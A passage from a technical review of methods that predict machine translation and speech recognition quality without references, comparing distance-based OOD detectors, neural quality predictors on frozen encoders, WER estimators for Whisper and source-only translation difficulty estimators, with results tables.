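| Other domain | None | 0% | 43.3 | 46.2 |
| Other domain | Mahalanobis distance | 62.7% | 43.1 | 45.4 |
| Other domain | Information projection | 63.1% | 37.4 | 46.3 |
| Other domain | Likelihood | 24.2% | 47.5 | 50.9 |
| Wrong language | None | 0% | 18.3 | 50.1 |
| Wrong language | Mahalanobis distance | 60.1% | 20.6 | 55.3 |
| Wrong language | Information projection | 57.0% | 24.7 | 55.6 |
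| Wrong language | Likelihood | 64.6% | 22.4 | 59.7 |

On text from other domains, the Mahalanobis filter removed almost two thirds of the unusual inputs, but the remaining ones were no better than before. It had discarded good and bad translations alike. Information projection did worse, since the BLEU of the unusual inputs it kept was almost six points lower. It had mostly removed inputs that the model translates well. (The figures are averages over several data sets, so the last column isn't a simple mix of familiar and unusual inputs.)

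Filtering by likelihood removed far fewer unusual inputs but improved quality the most. The comparison somewhat favours likelihood, because Darrin and colleagues trained the translation model further on development data for this score only. They recommend their own method, which measures how far each token distribution is from a uniform one. It raised overall BLEU by 1.9 points on inputs from other domains. On inputs in the wrong language, the gain was 11.5 points, the largest of any filter.

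The two kinds of input give such different results because the model handles one much worse than the other. Without a filter, text from other domains scored only 3.6 BLEU points below familiar text, so removing it could barely raise the average. Text in the wrong language scored 42 points lower, and every filter in the table improved the system. An OOD filter is useful when the model handles almost all unusual inputs badly, and a user can't determine that from distance alone.

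*VLA-Scope* (2026) found similar variation in a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. In 200 attempts under each kind of unusual condition, the robot failed 27.5% of the time when the layout of the scene had changed and 77.5% of the time when the camera had changed. Labeling both conditions out-of-distribution would hide this difference.

### Why a distance can be large for the wrong reasons

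In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that distance is not even a reliable sign that an input comes from another source. One problem they found in tests on image classifiers is that a model may never have learned the features that distinguish unfamiliar inputs. For example, when they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, Mahalanobis distance detected images of dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, because the model had encoded dogs much like cats.

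The other problem is that most directions in the encodings are irrelevant to any particular change. When Li and colleagues chose the number of principal components that worked best for a given OOD set, AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. But the components that worked best for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing which unusual inputs will arrive. They also report that relative distance doesn't solve this, because its background contains no information about the particular OOD inputs. Translation requires much more detailed encodings than sorting images into three classes, so missing features may be less of a problem for translation, but irrelevant directions are still a problem, as the calculation with 512 dimensions illustrates.

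### Distances in language models

Distance works poorly for finding wrong answers from language models. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on summarisation and question answering. As in the earlier translation work, they averaged the vectors across each whole sequence and measured distances between these averages. In most cases, Mahalanobis distance, relative distance and RDE ranked the outputs about as well as chance or worse. School mathematics problems were the only exception, and even there the probability of the answer did better.

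Agnimo, Korba and colleagues found the same in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which tested 46 scores on four tasks and three models. They looked for two kinds of hallucination: statements unsupported by the supplied text, even if true, and statements unsupported by the knowledge expected from the model's training. Mahalanobis distance and its relative version were each among the five worst scores in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and model, and RDE in 7. The models were small and dated from 2023, so newer ones might behave differently. Agnimo and colleagues suggest that hallucinated answers needn't look unusual, because they come from the same model as the correct ones.

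One solution is to measure distance from good outputs instead of from all the training data. Vazhentsev and colleagues (2025) computed the mean and covariance only from tokens in answers that had passed a quality check. They measured each token's distance at every layer, averaged each layer's distances over the tokens, and trained a linear regression to predict quality from those averages. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, measuring one distance to the tokens of correct predictions and another to those of incorrect ones. Both methods work better because they use quality labels, but they lose the main advantage of distance, which is that it needs none.

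The 2025 experiments also come closest to comparing distances with trained predictors. One baseline was SAPLMA, a small neural network trained on a language model's middle-layer vectors to predict whether an answer is true. With Llama and training data from the same task, its prediction rejection ratio ranged from 8% to 60%, clearly better than the unlabelled distances. When Vazhentsev and colleagues tested it on a task missing from its training data, the ratio ranged from −10% to 24%. Combining the trained distance score with the answer's probability did better in that test, at 23% to 77%. The probability alone reached 22% to 58%, so it may explain much of this robustness. All these methods scored finished answers, so the results may not apply to predictors that see only the input.

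No published work appears to compare a NAP with Mahalanobis distance on the same model and data. The NAP's average AUROC of 72% and the higher figures for relative distance come from different models, familiar domains and test sets, so they don't show which method detects OOD inputs better. A fair test would be simple because both methods can use the same frozen encoder. It would involve running the NAP's 206,112 training sentences through the encoder once, computing the mean and covariance of their encodings, doing the same for a background corpus, and scoring the same test sets with both methods. Relative distance might well detect unfamiliar text better than the NAP. But it doesn't take into account how well the model translated its training examples, so a NAP trained on BERTScore should better predict which translations are poor.

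## How closely do the predictors match actual translation and transcription errors?

Among sentences from a single source, a sentence's distance from the training data hardly predicts whether a model will translate it badly. Fathullah and colleagues trained NAPs to predict the BERTScore of T5's translations and the WER of Whisper's transcripts.

### Ranking translations by BERTScore

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each of three scores and the BERTScore of T5 Large's translations. Confidence and entropy come from T5, which has to translate the sentence first. The NAP uses the large encoder with attention pooling. Repeated runs differed by about 0.02.

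| Test set | Confidence | Entropy | NAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks, 2017 (familiar) | 0.166 | 0.416 | 0.456 |
| Talks, 2016 (familiar) | 0.116 | 0.373 | 0.381 |
| News, 2019 | 0.329 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| News, 2020 | 0.342 | 0.383 | 0.393 |
| Medical, development set | 0.414 | 0.455 | 0.448 |
| Medical, test set | 0.429 | 0.461 | 0.452 |
| Average | 0.299 | 0.413 | 0.420 |

The NAP clearly beats entropy only on the 2017 talks, which come from the same collection as its training data. On the four news and medical sets, the NAP averages 0.421 and entropy averages 0.423, so the two are about equally accurate on unfamiliar text. The NAP is 46 times faster because it skips the translation.

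Both correlations are modest. If the scores and the qualities followed a joint normal distribution, a predictor with a Spearman correlation of 0.42 would order about 64% of sentence pairs correctly. On the 2017 talks, the NAP would order 66% correctly and entropy 64%.

The NAP outperforms confidence by 0.12 on average but entropy by less than 0.01. Entropy therefore did better than confidence here, whereas Malinin and Gales found that confidence ranked translations better than entropy. They used an ensemble and BLEU, while Fathullah and colleagues used a single model and BERTScore, and either difference could have affected the order. Fathullah and colleagues didn't test how well disagreement within their three-model ensemble predicts BERTScore.

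Using a much smaller encoder reduces accuracy only slightly. A NAP on T5 Small's encoder, with attention pooling, averages 0.392 when it predicts the quality of T5 Large's translations. The choice of pooling method matters even less here, since the large NAP averages 0.416 when it uses the plain mean of the vectors.

Each of these correlations compares sentences within one test set. A service that receives talks, news and medical text together also needs to rank sentences from different sources against each other, but Fathullah and colleagues don't report correlations for mixed test sets. Mixing sources can change the result, as in Ren and colleagues' experiments, where relative distance was much more useful across sources than within them. The table omits the Reddit comments and Kyoto articles from the OOD tests because their references are in Japanese and the model translates into German.

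### Discarding the worst translations

Fathullah and colleagues also tested how much quality improves when a user discards the outputs with the worst scores, which a correlation does not directly measure. In a filtering test like that of Ren and colleagues, they removed the sentences with the worst scores first and averaged the BERTScore of the rest.

The average BERTScore falls whenever the predictor removes sentences that score higher on average than the ones it keeps. For example, if 200 sentences average 75 and the predictor removes 50 that average 78, the remaining 150 average 74.

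NAPs with attention pooling came closest to a steady rise in average quality as sentences were removed, on both the 2017 talks and the 2020 news. Entropy did fairly well on the talks, but on the news the average stopped improving as more sentences were removed. Fathullah and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence in poor translations.

Entropy can fail on the 2020 news even though its correlation there (0.383) is almost the same as the NAP's (0.393), because the correlation depends on all the sentences, while the published curves start after 85% have been discarded. The curves therefore show how well each score picks out the very best translations. Only about 210 of the 1,418 news sentences remain at 85%, and about 35 at 97.5%, so a few confident mistakes can distort the curve. Few users would discard that much text, so the curves are more relevant to someone who wants a small set of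 reliable translations, for example as training data, than to a service that wants to withhold the worst tenth.

### Predicting Whisper's word error rate

For speech, Fathullah and colleagues used Whisper Large-V2 without further training and trained the NAPs on LibriSpeech's 960 hours of audiobooks. They tested the NAPs on two sets of held-out recordings, a clean set (Whisper's WER is 2.9%) and a harder, noisier set (5.2%). The table shows the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the recordings' actual WERs. Repeated runs differed by about 0.01.

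| Score | Clean recordings | Harder recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's confidence | 0.133 | 0.519 |
| Whisper's entropy | 0.168 | 0.601 |
| Medium NAP, average pooling | 0.363 | 0.424 |
| Medium NAP, attention pooling | 0.497 | 0.590 |
| Large NAP, average pooling | 0.339 | 0.438 |
| Large NAP, attention pooling | 0.472 | 0.615 |

With attention pooling, the NAPs predict word error rate (WER) far better than entropy does on clean recordings and about as well on harder ones. Even the best result on clean recordings leaves about three quarters of the variation in WER unexplained.

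Pearson correlation may exaggerate the gap on clean speech. The NAP was trained directly to maximise its Pearson correlation with WER, whereas entropy need not rise linearly with WER. If a score's relationship with WER is curved, its Pearson correlation is lower even when it ranks recordings well.

Outliers could also lower the correlation. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and each repetition counts as inserted words. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), which tests recognisers on noisy speech processed by enhancement software, reports word accuracies as low as −2061% (a WER of 2161%) for Whisper because of such loops. Much smaller outliers would distort the results on audiobooks. Suppose the WERs of the 2,620 clean recordings have a standard deviation of 8 points, apart from one transcript with a WER of 500%. That transcript would account for about 60% of the variance. A predictor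 that was exactly right about every other recording but gave this one an average score would have a correlation of only 0.64. Entropy could easily miss such a case, because repeated text makes another repetition more probable, so the model may well be confident. Fathullah and colleagues mention no upper limit on the WERs they used.

The filtering test at least partly avoids both problems with Pearson correlation. It depends only on the order of the scores, and it uses the WER of all remaining recordings together, so one short, badly garbled clip has less influence. On the harder recordings, filtering by confidence, entropy or the NAPs lowered the WER. On the clean recordings, removing the transcripts with the worst confidence or entropy scores raised the WER in some ranges. The NAPs with attention pooling did better, so their advantage on clean speech isn't just due to the correlation measure.

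### Why padding makes pooling important

Attention pooling helps much more in speech than in translation. For speech, it raises the correlations of the medium and large NAPs by 0.13 to 0.18, compared with 0.004 for the large translation NAP. This is probably because Whisper pads every clip to 30 seconds.

The clean test recordings average 20 words, or about 7.4 seconds at the reading speed of the training data. Their speech fills about a quarter of the window, so padding makes up three quarters of a plain average of the encodings. If attention pooling gives every padding position a similarity score 3 lower than that of every speech position, each padding vector gets e⁻³, or about 5%, of the weight of a speech vector. The padding's share of the pooled vector then falls from 75% to 13%.

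Plain averaging also makes the pooled vector depend on a clip's length as well as its contents. Speech makes up a sixth of the average for a 5-second clip and half of it for a 15-second clip, so two equally clear recordings can have very different pooled vectors. The small network on top has to learn to correct for this.

Attention could also help by giving more weight to a noisy or mumbled passage. Comparing the two pooling methods on clips that fill the whole window would show how much of the gain comes from the padding.

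### Estimators that use phonemes or a transcript

Researchers were estimating WER without references before NAPs. *Word Error Rate Estimation Without ASR Output* (Ali and Renals, 2020) measured how the accuracy of these estimates depends on the estimator's inputs. Ali and Renals trained their system, e-WER2, on about 10 hours of Arabic television and tested it on about three hours from other broadcasters. The recogniser's actual WER on the test recordings was 28.5%. Each row of the table adds one kind of input to the row above.

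| What the estimator receives | Correlation with WER | Estimated overall WER |
|---|---|---|
| Basic acoustic features | 0.11 | 46.1% |
| Phonemes | 0.56 | 30.9% |
| The recogniser's transcript | 0.72 | 22.4% |
| The recogniser's internal scores | 0.81 | 27.7% |

The basic acoustic features, which describe the frequencies in each 25-millisecond slice of sound, are almost useless alone. Phonemes, the individual speech sounds, raise the correlation to 0.56 without access to the recogniser whose errors the system estimates. But a separate phoneme recogniser has to produce them, so this version still requires a kind of decoding. Ali and Renals used a Hungarian phoneme recogniser and found that an Arabic one gave similar results.

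An estimate of the overall WER can be accurate even when the estimates for single sentences are not, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The version with phonemes but no transcript was 2.4 points off the overall WER, while the version with the transcript was 6.1 points off, even though it ranked sentences better. An accurate average is enough for a company that wants to know how its recogniser performs on a new archive, but to find the recordings that need correction, it needs estimates that correlate with the actual error rates of individual recordings.

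Park and colleagues' estimator, Fe-WER, had a much higher correlation of 0.89 on Whisper's transcripts of 842 short segments from TED talks. It estimated the overall WER at 10.4%, close to the actual 10.9%. Fe-WER needs the transcript, so it avoids decoding only when a transcript already exists, although Park and colleagues describe estimators of this kind as avoiding decoding.

The transcript also contributes less than the difference between 0.89 and the NAP's 0.50 to 0.61 suggests, because WER was easier to predict on the TED data. Park and colleagues capped WER at 100%, which removes extreme outliers, and limited the number of error-free transcripts. The confidence of the same Whisper model, also with greedy decoding, had a correlation of 0.69 with WER on their data, compared with 0.13 and 0.52 on the two audiobook sets.

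Fe-WER is less accurate when the recogniser or the kind of speech changes. *Automatic Speech Recognition System-Independent Word Error Rate Estimation*, by the same group, compares it with a version trained on simulated errors. To simulate errors, the group deleted random words from the references, replaced others with similar-sounding words, such as "born" with "borne", and inserted words probable in context. Both versions in the table were trained on TED talks, and Fe-WER used Whisper's transcripts of them. The figures are correlations with WER, and the last four rows average over five recognisers.

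| Test transcripts | Trained on Whisper's errors | Trained on simulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks, Whisper only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| TED talks | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Business meetings | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Telephone conversations | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| *Wall Street Journal* texts read aloud | 0.26 | 0.39 |

Training on Whisper's own errors works best for predicting its errors on familiar speech, but training on simulated errors works better everywhere else in the table. On the newspaper texts, training on transcripts from another recogniser, wav2vec 2.0, worked better than training on simulated errors, reaching 0.53. Estimates also improved when the simulated transcripts had about as many errors as the test transcripts, but a user wouldn't know that number in advance.

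These results are a reason for caution about NAPs, because each one learns to predict the errors of one recogniser on one kind of speech. Fathullah and colleagues trained and tested theirs on audiobooks, so their experiments don't show how accurate a NAP would be on meetings or phone calls.

### Overlapping voices

*ReFESS-QI* (Frummer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested a transcript-free predictor on much harder recordings, in which two people talk at once. Speech separation software splits each recording into two tracks. The predictor runs the mixture and both tracks through a pretrained speech encoder and estimates the WER that Whisper large-v3 would have on each track. Running this encoder is an extra step, since the predictor doesn't use Whisper's own encodings.

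On artificial mixtures with noise and echo, the predictions' correlation with the actual WER was 0.70 with a frozen encoder and 0.78 when the encoder was trained too. This supports Fathullah and colleagues' expectation that training the encoder would improve a NAP. A version of Park and colleagues' estimator, which also receives the transcript, reached 0.75. On real recordings of overlapping speakers, the correlation fell to 0.55 for the predictor with the trained encoder and 0.41 for the transcript-based estimator.

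For overlapping speech, a transcript seems to add little to a prediction made from the encodings, possibly because most errors come from audible interference, which the encodings reflect directly. The correlation on artificial mixtures is high partly because Whisper's WER, which averaged about 50%, varied widely between recordings, and because the same separation programs produced the training and test tracks.

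### Noise, echo and an unfamiliar speaker

*Audio LLMs Know When They Can't Hear You* (Javadi, Dixit and colleagues, 2026), from Apple, is the most direct successor to the speech NAP. It studies audio language models, which pass the encodings of a recording to a large language model so that users can talk to it. If the model mishears a question, it may confidently answer a different one. Much like a NAP, the paper's predictor uses the frozen audio encoder, a learned weighted average and a small network. It sorts recordings into four classes by the expected WER of the model's transcript: zero, up to 10%, up to 30%, and higher.

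To create training labels, they mixed clean recordings with noise or music at different strengths, sometimes after adding echo. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) expresses the strength in decibels:

SNR = 20 log₁₀(speech amplitude / noise amplitude)

An SNR of 20 decibels means the speech has ten times the amplitude of the noise, and 0 decibels means the amplitudes are equal. For each pair of recording and noise, a search found the lowest SNR that kept the model's WER at zero, the lowest that kept it to at most 10%, and the lowest that kept it to at most 30%. If these limits were 12, 5 and −1 decibels for one pair, a mixture at 8 decibels would belong to the class with a WER of up to 10%. The limits varied widely between pairs, even for the same type of noise.

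The table compares four methods on three models by macro-F1, in percent. Macro-F1 is the average of the F scores for each class, and the F score combines precision and recall, as in BERTScore. The first number in each cell is for familiar sources of speech and noise, and the second is for a new speaker, city noise and echoes from real rooms. The uncertainty column uses token probability or entropy, whichever did better in each test.

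| Model | Encoder predictor | Token uncertainty | Fe-WER | SNR alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 81.1 / 78.1 | 66.7 / 66.2 | 70.8 / 64.7 | 57.9 / 51.6 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 87.0 / 83.5 | 81.9 / 79.8 | 75.4 / 70.5 | 60.7 / 54.4 |
| MOSS-Audio | 83.0 / 81.6 | 74.8 / 76.8 | 72.3 / 69.2 | 55.4 / 52.0 |

The encoder predictor is the best method in every test, and it loses at most 3.5 points on new sources. It also does much better than the exact SNR, so it must detect more than the amount of noise. Its lead over token uncertainty on new sources is 12 points for Qwen2-Audio but only 4 to 5 points for the other two models. Token uncertainty was at a slight disadvantage because Javadi and colleagues fitted only three thresholds to it, while the predictor could learn from the full encodings.

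Asking the models directly to predict their own errors worked badly. When Javadi and colleagues asked them whether their transcript of a recording would be free of errors, the models usually answered yes, even for recordings they then transcribed with many errors. Showing the models one reliable and one unreliable example helped only a little.

These results apply less widely because of how Javadi and colleagues selected recordings. They excluded every recording on which the model's WER was 5% or more before they added noise, and every pair whose limits were less than one decibel apart. They kept 80% to 88% of the pairs. The remaining errors come almost entirely from added noise and echo, and the classes are easier to separate than they would be in ordinary recordings. The predictor recognised 98.6% to 99.5% of the recordings that the model could transcribe perfectly, so a system using it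 would rarely ask a user to repeat a clear question. The predictor might still fail to flag an error when the model gets an unusual name wrong in a clear recording.

Pooling and layer choice affected the results differently than in Fathullah and colleagues' experiments. On Qwen2-Audio, replacing a plain average with learned weights raised the macro-F1 only from 79.7% to 81.1%, a much smaller gain than for Whisper. Predictions generally improved with deeper encoder layers in all three models, whereas with T5 the middle layers had been almost as good as the last one for detecting unfamiliar text.

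Labels from one model don't always work for another. Predictors for MOSS-Audio lost 10 to 13 points of accuracy when they were trained on the SNR limits of the other two models. Measuring MOSS-Audio's true limits on 5% of the pairs and shifting the rest to match reduced the loss to about two points. A developer could therefore adapt existing labels to a new model without repeating the whole search.

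### Accents, specialised speech and invented text

Recent work on accents and specialised speech mostly relies on transcripts. In *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics*, Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) estimated the WER of more than 40 recognisers from how well the vectors of the recording and the transcript match, and how much the transcript differs from that of a second, strong recogniser. Both recognisers therefore have to decode the recording.

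The table shows its estimates for Whisper large-v3 on four kinds of speech that were absent from the training data.

| Speech | Actual WER | Estimated WER |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy audiobook recordings | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Accented parliamentary speech | 19.2% | 18.1% |
| Medical consultations | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Air traffic control | 64.7% | 73.9% |

Waheed and colleagues state that their estimates are always within ten points of the actual WER, but their results include larger errors. For another recogniser, Canary, the estimated WER on accented speech was 12.1% and the actual WER was 23.2%. Estimates will be too low whenever both recognisers make the same mistakes, which is plausible for strong accents and medical terms.

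Almost all the accuracy comes from the second recogniser's transcript. With both features, the estimated number of wrong words in a recording was off by 1.05 on average. Leaving out the match between recording and transcript made no difference, but leaving out the second recogniser's transcript increased the error to 3.22. *Multimodal Consistency-Guided Reference-Free Data Selection for ASR Accent Adaptation* (2026) nevertheless uses vectors from the same pretrained encoders to predict WER, and selects transcripts for adapting a recogniser to new accents partly on that basis. *Read What You Hear* tests a transcript by measuring the probability that a speech synthesis model assigns to the recording, given the transcript. Choosing transcripts by this score reduced errors by up to 20%, with especially large gains in noise.

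None of these experiments shows whether encodings alone can predict errors on accented speech. Errors caused by accents may be harder to predict than errors caused by noise, because noise can be heard in the recording itself, whereas an accent causes errors only if the recogniser hasn't learned it.

Whisper sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody spoke, and this is another case where decoding may provide information that the encodings lack. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański et al., 2026) compared three ways of detecting these hallucinations in transcripts by Whisper large-v3: measures computed from the text, judgments by a language model, and probes, which are small classifiers trained on the decoder's internal vectors. The probes were the best single method, and they needed no reference transcript. However, the decoder's vectors exist only once decoding has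 begun, so the probes can't save the time spent producing an invented sentence.

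## Does the predictor read the model's own state or only the difficulty of the input?

A quality predictor can forecast transcription errors caused by noise from the difficulty of the recording alone, but it needs information about the particular recogniser to forecast errors caused by an accent.

The encodings could contain information about both the input's difficulty and the model's own state. They describe the input, so a predictor can use them to detect long sentences, unusual words or background noise. They also depend on the model's training, and may look different when the model has never learned a word. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives an example of a predictor that uses only information about the input. Suppose a language model can answer few history questions but can answer those about Abraham Lincoln. A predictor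 that has learned to recognise history questions will forecast a wrong answer about Lincoln, because it detects the subject of the question and not whether the model can answer it.

If a predictor depends on the model's state, it should get worse when its input comes from another encoder instead of the model's own. If it depends only on the input's difficulty, any good encoder should work equally well, and simple features of the text might be enough.

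The training scores also carry information about the model. If T5 always mistranslates "bank", a predictor built on an unrelated encoder can learn from T5's scores that sentences containing "bank" turn out badly. So a predictor that works with an unrelated encoder doesn't need the model's own encodings, but it may still have learned the model's particular weaknesses as well as general difficulty.

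### Replacing T5's encoder

Fathullah and colleagues tried such a swap by training NAPs on six encoders unrelated to T5. They kept the mutual information of their three T5 models as the target and measured how well each NAP detected OOD text. RoBERTa and ALBERT are English encoders, and XLM-RoBERTa is multilingual. The table shows the AUROC in percent for three of the six test sets and the average over all six.

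| Encoder | Time | Medical, test set | Reddit comments | Kyoto articles | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 Large | 17.9 s | 81.2 | 71.4 | 54.7 | 72.3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa Large | 19.2 s | 83.0 | 61.6 | 62.3 | 72.3 |
| XLM-RoBERTa Base | 4.5 s | 72.1 | 61.7 | 62.6 | 68.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 17.5 s | 78.0 | 62.1 | 62.1 | 68.5 |
| RoBERTa Base | 4.3 s | 81.9 | 61.6 | 61.7 | 70.1 |
| ALBERT Large | 19.4 s | 74.2 | 68.3 | 43.0 | 64.6 |
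| ALBERT Base | 4.8 s | 75.8 | 63.5 | 51.4 | 65.4 |

Detecting unfamiliar text by predicting T5's disagreement doesn't require T5's encodings. XLM-RoBERTa Large matches T5's encoder on average, and RoBERTa Base comes within about two points in a quarter of the time. ALBERT does worse, but even its NAPs beat the T5 ensemble's average of 61.4%.

Despite the equal averages, the encoders differ on individual datasets. T5's encoder is the best of the seven on Reddit comments, ten points better than XLM-RoBERTa Large, but it is almost eight points worse than XLM-RoBERTa Large on the Kyoto articles. This could mean that T5's encodings reveal how badly T5 copes with slang and typing errors, but it could also be a side effect of how T5 splits misspelt words into tokens.

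The swap is also an easy test for a foreign encoder to pass, because news and medical text differ from talks in topic and style, which any good encoder represents. Fathullah and colleagues don't report how closely the swapped NAPs matched the mutual information itself, and they didn't use the foreign encoders to predict BERTScore.

The paper's closest test for quality was a NAP on T5 Small's encoder, which predicted BERTScore almost as well as the NAP on T5 Large's encoder but predicted entropy much less well. Entropy may depend more on the large model's own state, or the large encoder may represent sentences better. Predicting T5 Large's entropy from XLM-RoBERTa Large would help decide between these explanations.

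### Estimating difficulty from the text

If input difficulty explains most of a predictor's success, an estimator without access to the translation system should also do well. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *PreQuEL*, introduced the task of predicting from a source sentence how well a machine will translate it. They observed that one can define the task for a particular system or for the state of the art in general. A NAP trained on BERTScore predicts quality for a particular system, whereas a difficulty estimator predicts it for state-of-the-art systems in general.

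Proietti, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, ran the first large comparison of such estimators. They define the difficulty of a text x for a system m and a target language l as the score d that a human rater gave to m's translation of x into l. A low score means a difficult text. To test an estimator, they take one system and one language, rank all the texts by predicted and by actual score, and compute the Kendall correlation τ between the two rankings. They then average over the systems for each language, and over the languages:

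DEC = (1/L) Σₗ (1/Mₗ) Σₘ τ(predictions, actual scores of system m in language l)

Here L is the number of languages, Mₗ is the number of systems for language l, and DEC stands for difficulty estimation correlation.

An estimator that reads only the text gives every system the same prediction, so its DEC is limited by how much the systems agree. Suppose one system scores 95, 75 and 60 on three texts and another scores 70, 85 and 60. The averages for the three texts are 82.5, 80 and 60. An estimator that predicted these averages exactly would have a correlation of 1 with the first system but only 0.33 with the second, which did better on the second text than on the first. Its DEC would be 0.67.

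Proietti and colleagues used translations from the 2024 WMT conference. For nine language pairs, raters had marked errors and scored each translation out of 100. For three pairs, experts had classified the errors, and each error lowered the score. The table shows the DEC of several estimators on both sets. The oracle is the average of the human scores over all systems and languages.

| Estimator | Scores out of 100 | Error penalties |
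|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Sentinel-src-24 | 0.182 | 0.246 |
| Text length | 0.121 | 0.222 |
| Height of the sentence's grammatical tree | 0.080 | 0.170 |
| Word rarity | −0.040 | −0.052 |
| Command A, told the target language | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-4o, told the target language | 0.080 | 0.090 |
| XCOMET's scores for four other systems' translations | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| XCOMET's score for the system's own translation | 0.221 | 0.278 |

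Sentinel-src-24 is XLM-RoBERTa Large with a small network on top, much like a NAP that uses another model's encoder. Its training data pair each source text with human scores for translations by many systems. Training minimises the squared error, which is lowest when the prediction for a text is the mean of its scores. The model therefore learns to predict average quality across systems without any explicit averaging.

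On the scores out of 100, Sentinel-src-24 reaches about 80% of the oracle's correlation and comes close to XCOMET, which takes the translation as input. The source text therefore contains much of the information that a good quality metric uses to rank one system's translations of different texts.

A large part of that information is length. With error penalties, text length alone reaches 0.222, compared with 0.246 for Sentinel-src-24. Length probably does this well because longer texts leave more room for errors. With scores out of 100, Sentinel-src-24 leads length more clearly. Its predictions have a Pearson correlation of −0.66 with length, compared with only −0.22 for the oracle's scores. This difference doesn't prove that Sentinel-src-24 gives length too much weight, because predictions based on a few features normally follow each feature more closely than noisy human scores do.

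The language models prompted to judge difficulty, GPT-4o and Command A, did worse than a token count. Proietti and colleagues asked them what level of language proficiency a translator would need, but texts that are hard for human translators may not be the ones that machines translate badly.

Estimators also differ in how well they find the hardest texts. The average score over all texts was 84.4. Among the quarter that each method rated hardest, the average was 82.7 for length, 79.1 for Sentinel-src-24 and 74.9 for the oracle. For example, Sentinel rated the single word "Washington" as easy and the sentence "City get a nice easy draw at home" as difficult. That sentence is short but needs some knowledge of football.

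### How much difficulty is shared between systems

The oracle's correlation is low. Ignoring ties, a DEC of 0.224 means that perfect knowledge of average difficulty orders only about 61% of text pairs correctly for a given system. With error penalties, the figure is 70%. Adding knowledge of the target language raises the two DECs to 0.301 and 0.430.

Proietti and colleagues compared the scores of four translation systems and found Kendall correlations of 0.15 to 0.22, with GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 agreeing most. Correlations between the systems and a human translator were lower, at 0.11 to 0.14. Human raters are inconsistent, which lowers all these figures, so the variation that the systems don't share is partly noise and not only the weaknesses of individual systems.

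Zouhar, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Difficult-to-Translate Texts*, provide stronger evidence that some difficulty is specific to a system. They had a language model rewrite or invent English texts in ten steps to make a chosen translation system fail. The language model received the system's latest translation at each step, and at the end they kept the text with the worst estimated translation quality. When the language model invented texts to target Gemma 3, Gemma's estimated quality fell from 89 on ordinary texts to 55. The estimated quality of four other systems fell by an average of 21 points on the same texts, about 60% of Gemma's 35-point drop.

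Most of the difficulty therefore carried over to other systems, but a substantial part did not. The selection step exaggerates the system-specific part, because choosing the worst of many translations by one system also selects for bad luck and mistakes in the quality estimate, neither of which would recur with another system.

Zouhar and colleagues also trained a source-only version of MetricX, a translation metric from Google, to predict each text's average human score over all available translations. Averaged over all targeted systems, scores from the standard version, which reads the translation, fell from 87 on ordinary texts to 58 on the invented ones. Scores from the source-only version fell only from 94 to 91.

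This may be simply because the source-only version has a narrow range, though it looks like a failure to detect system-specific difficulty. That version still ranked the study's eight sets of texts in roughly the right order, with a Spearman correlation of about 0.8 with the average of two quality estimates. It would work for ranking these sets by difficulty, but would badly underestimate how poor the translations are.

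### The choice of quality measure

Whether a source text predicts quality also depends on how one measures quality. In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) used data from a real project that translated English Wikipedia sentences into French. The data contains 6,028 sentences, each with nine machine translations and one corrected version. Two people made the corrections, choosing one machine translation for each sentence and borrowing from the others.

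Marmonier and colleagues scored every candidate against the corrected version using COMET and translation edit rate (TER). TER is the number of edits needed to turn the candidate into the corrected version, divided by the corrected version's length. They then computed Kendall correlations separately for each of the nine systems.

| Predictor | Correlation with COMET | Correlation with TER |
|---|---|---|
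| Two Sentinel models | 0.30 to 0.46 | −0.05 to −0.16 |
| Sentence length | −0.26 to −0.33 | almost none |

The signs are as expected, because a high COMET score is good and a high TER, which means more editing, is bad. But the Sentinel models predict COMET much better than TER. Marmonier and colleagues suggest two reasons. Sentinel and COMET use the same kind of encoder and probably share training data, so they may share biases. COMET may also have learned to give long sentences lower scores because human raters did so in its training data.

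TER isn't neutral either. It favours the candidate the editor started from, and it counts a changed comma the same as a changed name. But if two people had to correct long sentences at about the same rate as short ones, a predictor that relies on length is a poor guide to how much work a sentence will need. The same caution applies to a NAP trained on COMET.

TER measures how much editing a translation needs. Its most consistent predictor was the surprisal of a small version of the translation model NLLB. Surprisal is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens of its own translations. It correlated with TER at 0.14 to 0.16 for most systems, including Llama 4 and other systems unrelated to NLLB. A predictor can therefore depend on one model's state and still mostly measure difficulty that other systems share.

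### Changing the encodings to improve the output

In *Efficient Sample-Specific Encoder Perturbations*, Fathullah and Gales (2024) used a NAP to change a model's output, which tests the connection between predictor and model more directly than a correlation does. Their main model was Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. It translated a million English sentences into German and another million into Spanish. They scored the translations with COMET and trained one NAP per language pair on Flan-T5's encoder.

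The table shows the Pearson correlation between the NAPs' predictions and the actual COMET scores.

| NAP trained on | English–German | English–Spanish | German–English | Spanish–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.756 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.387 |
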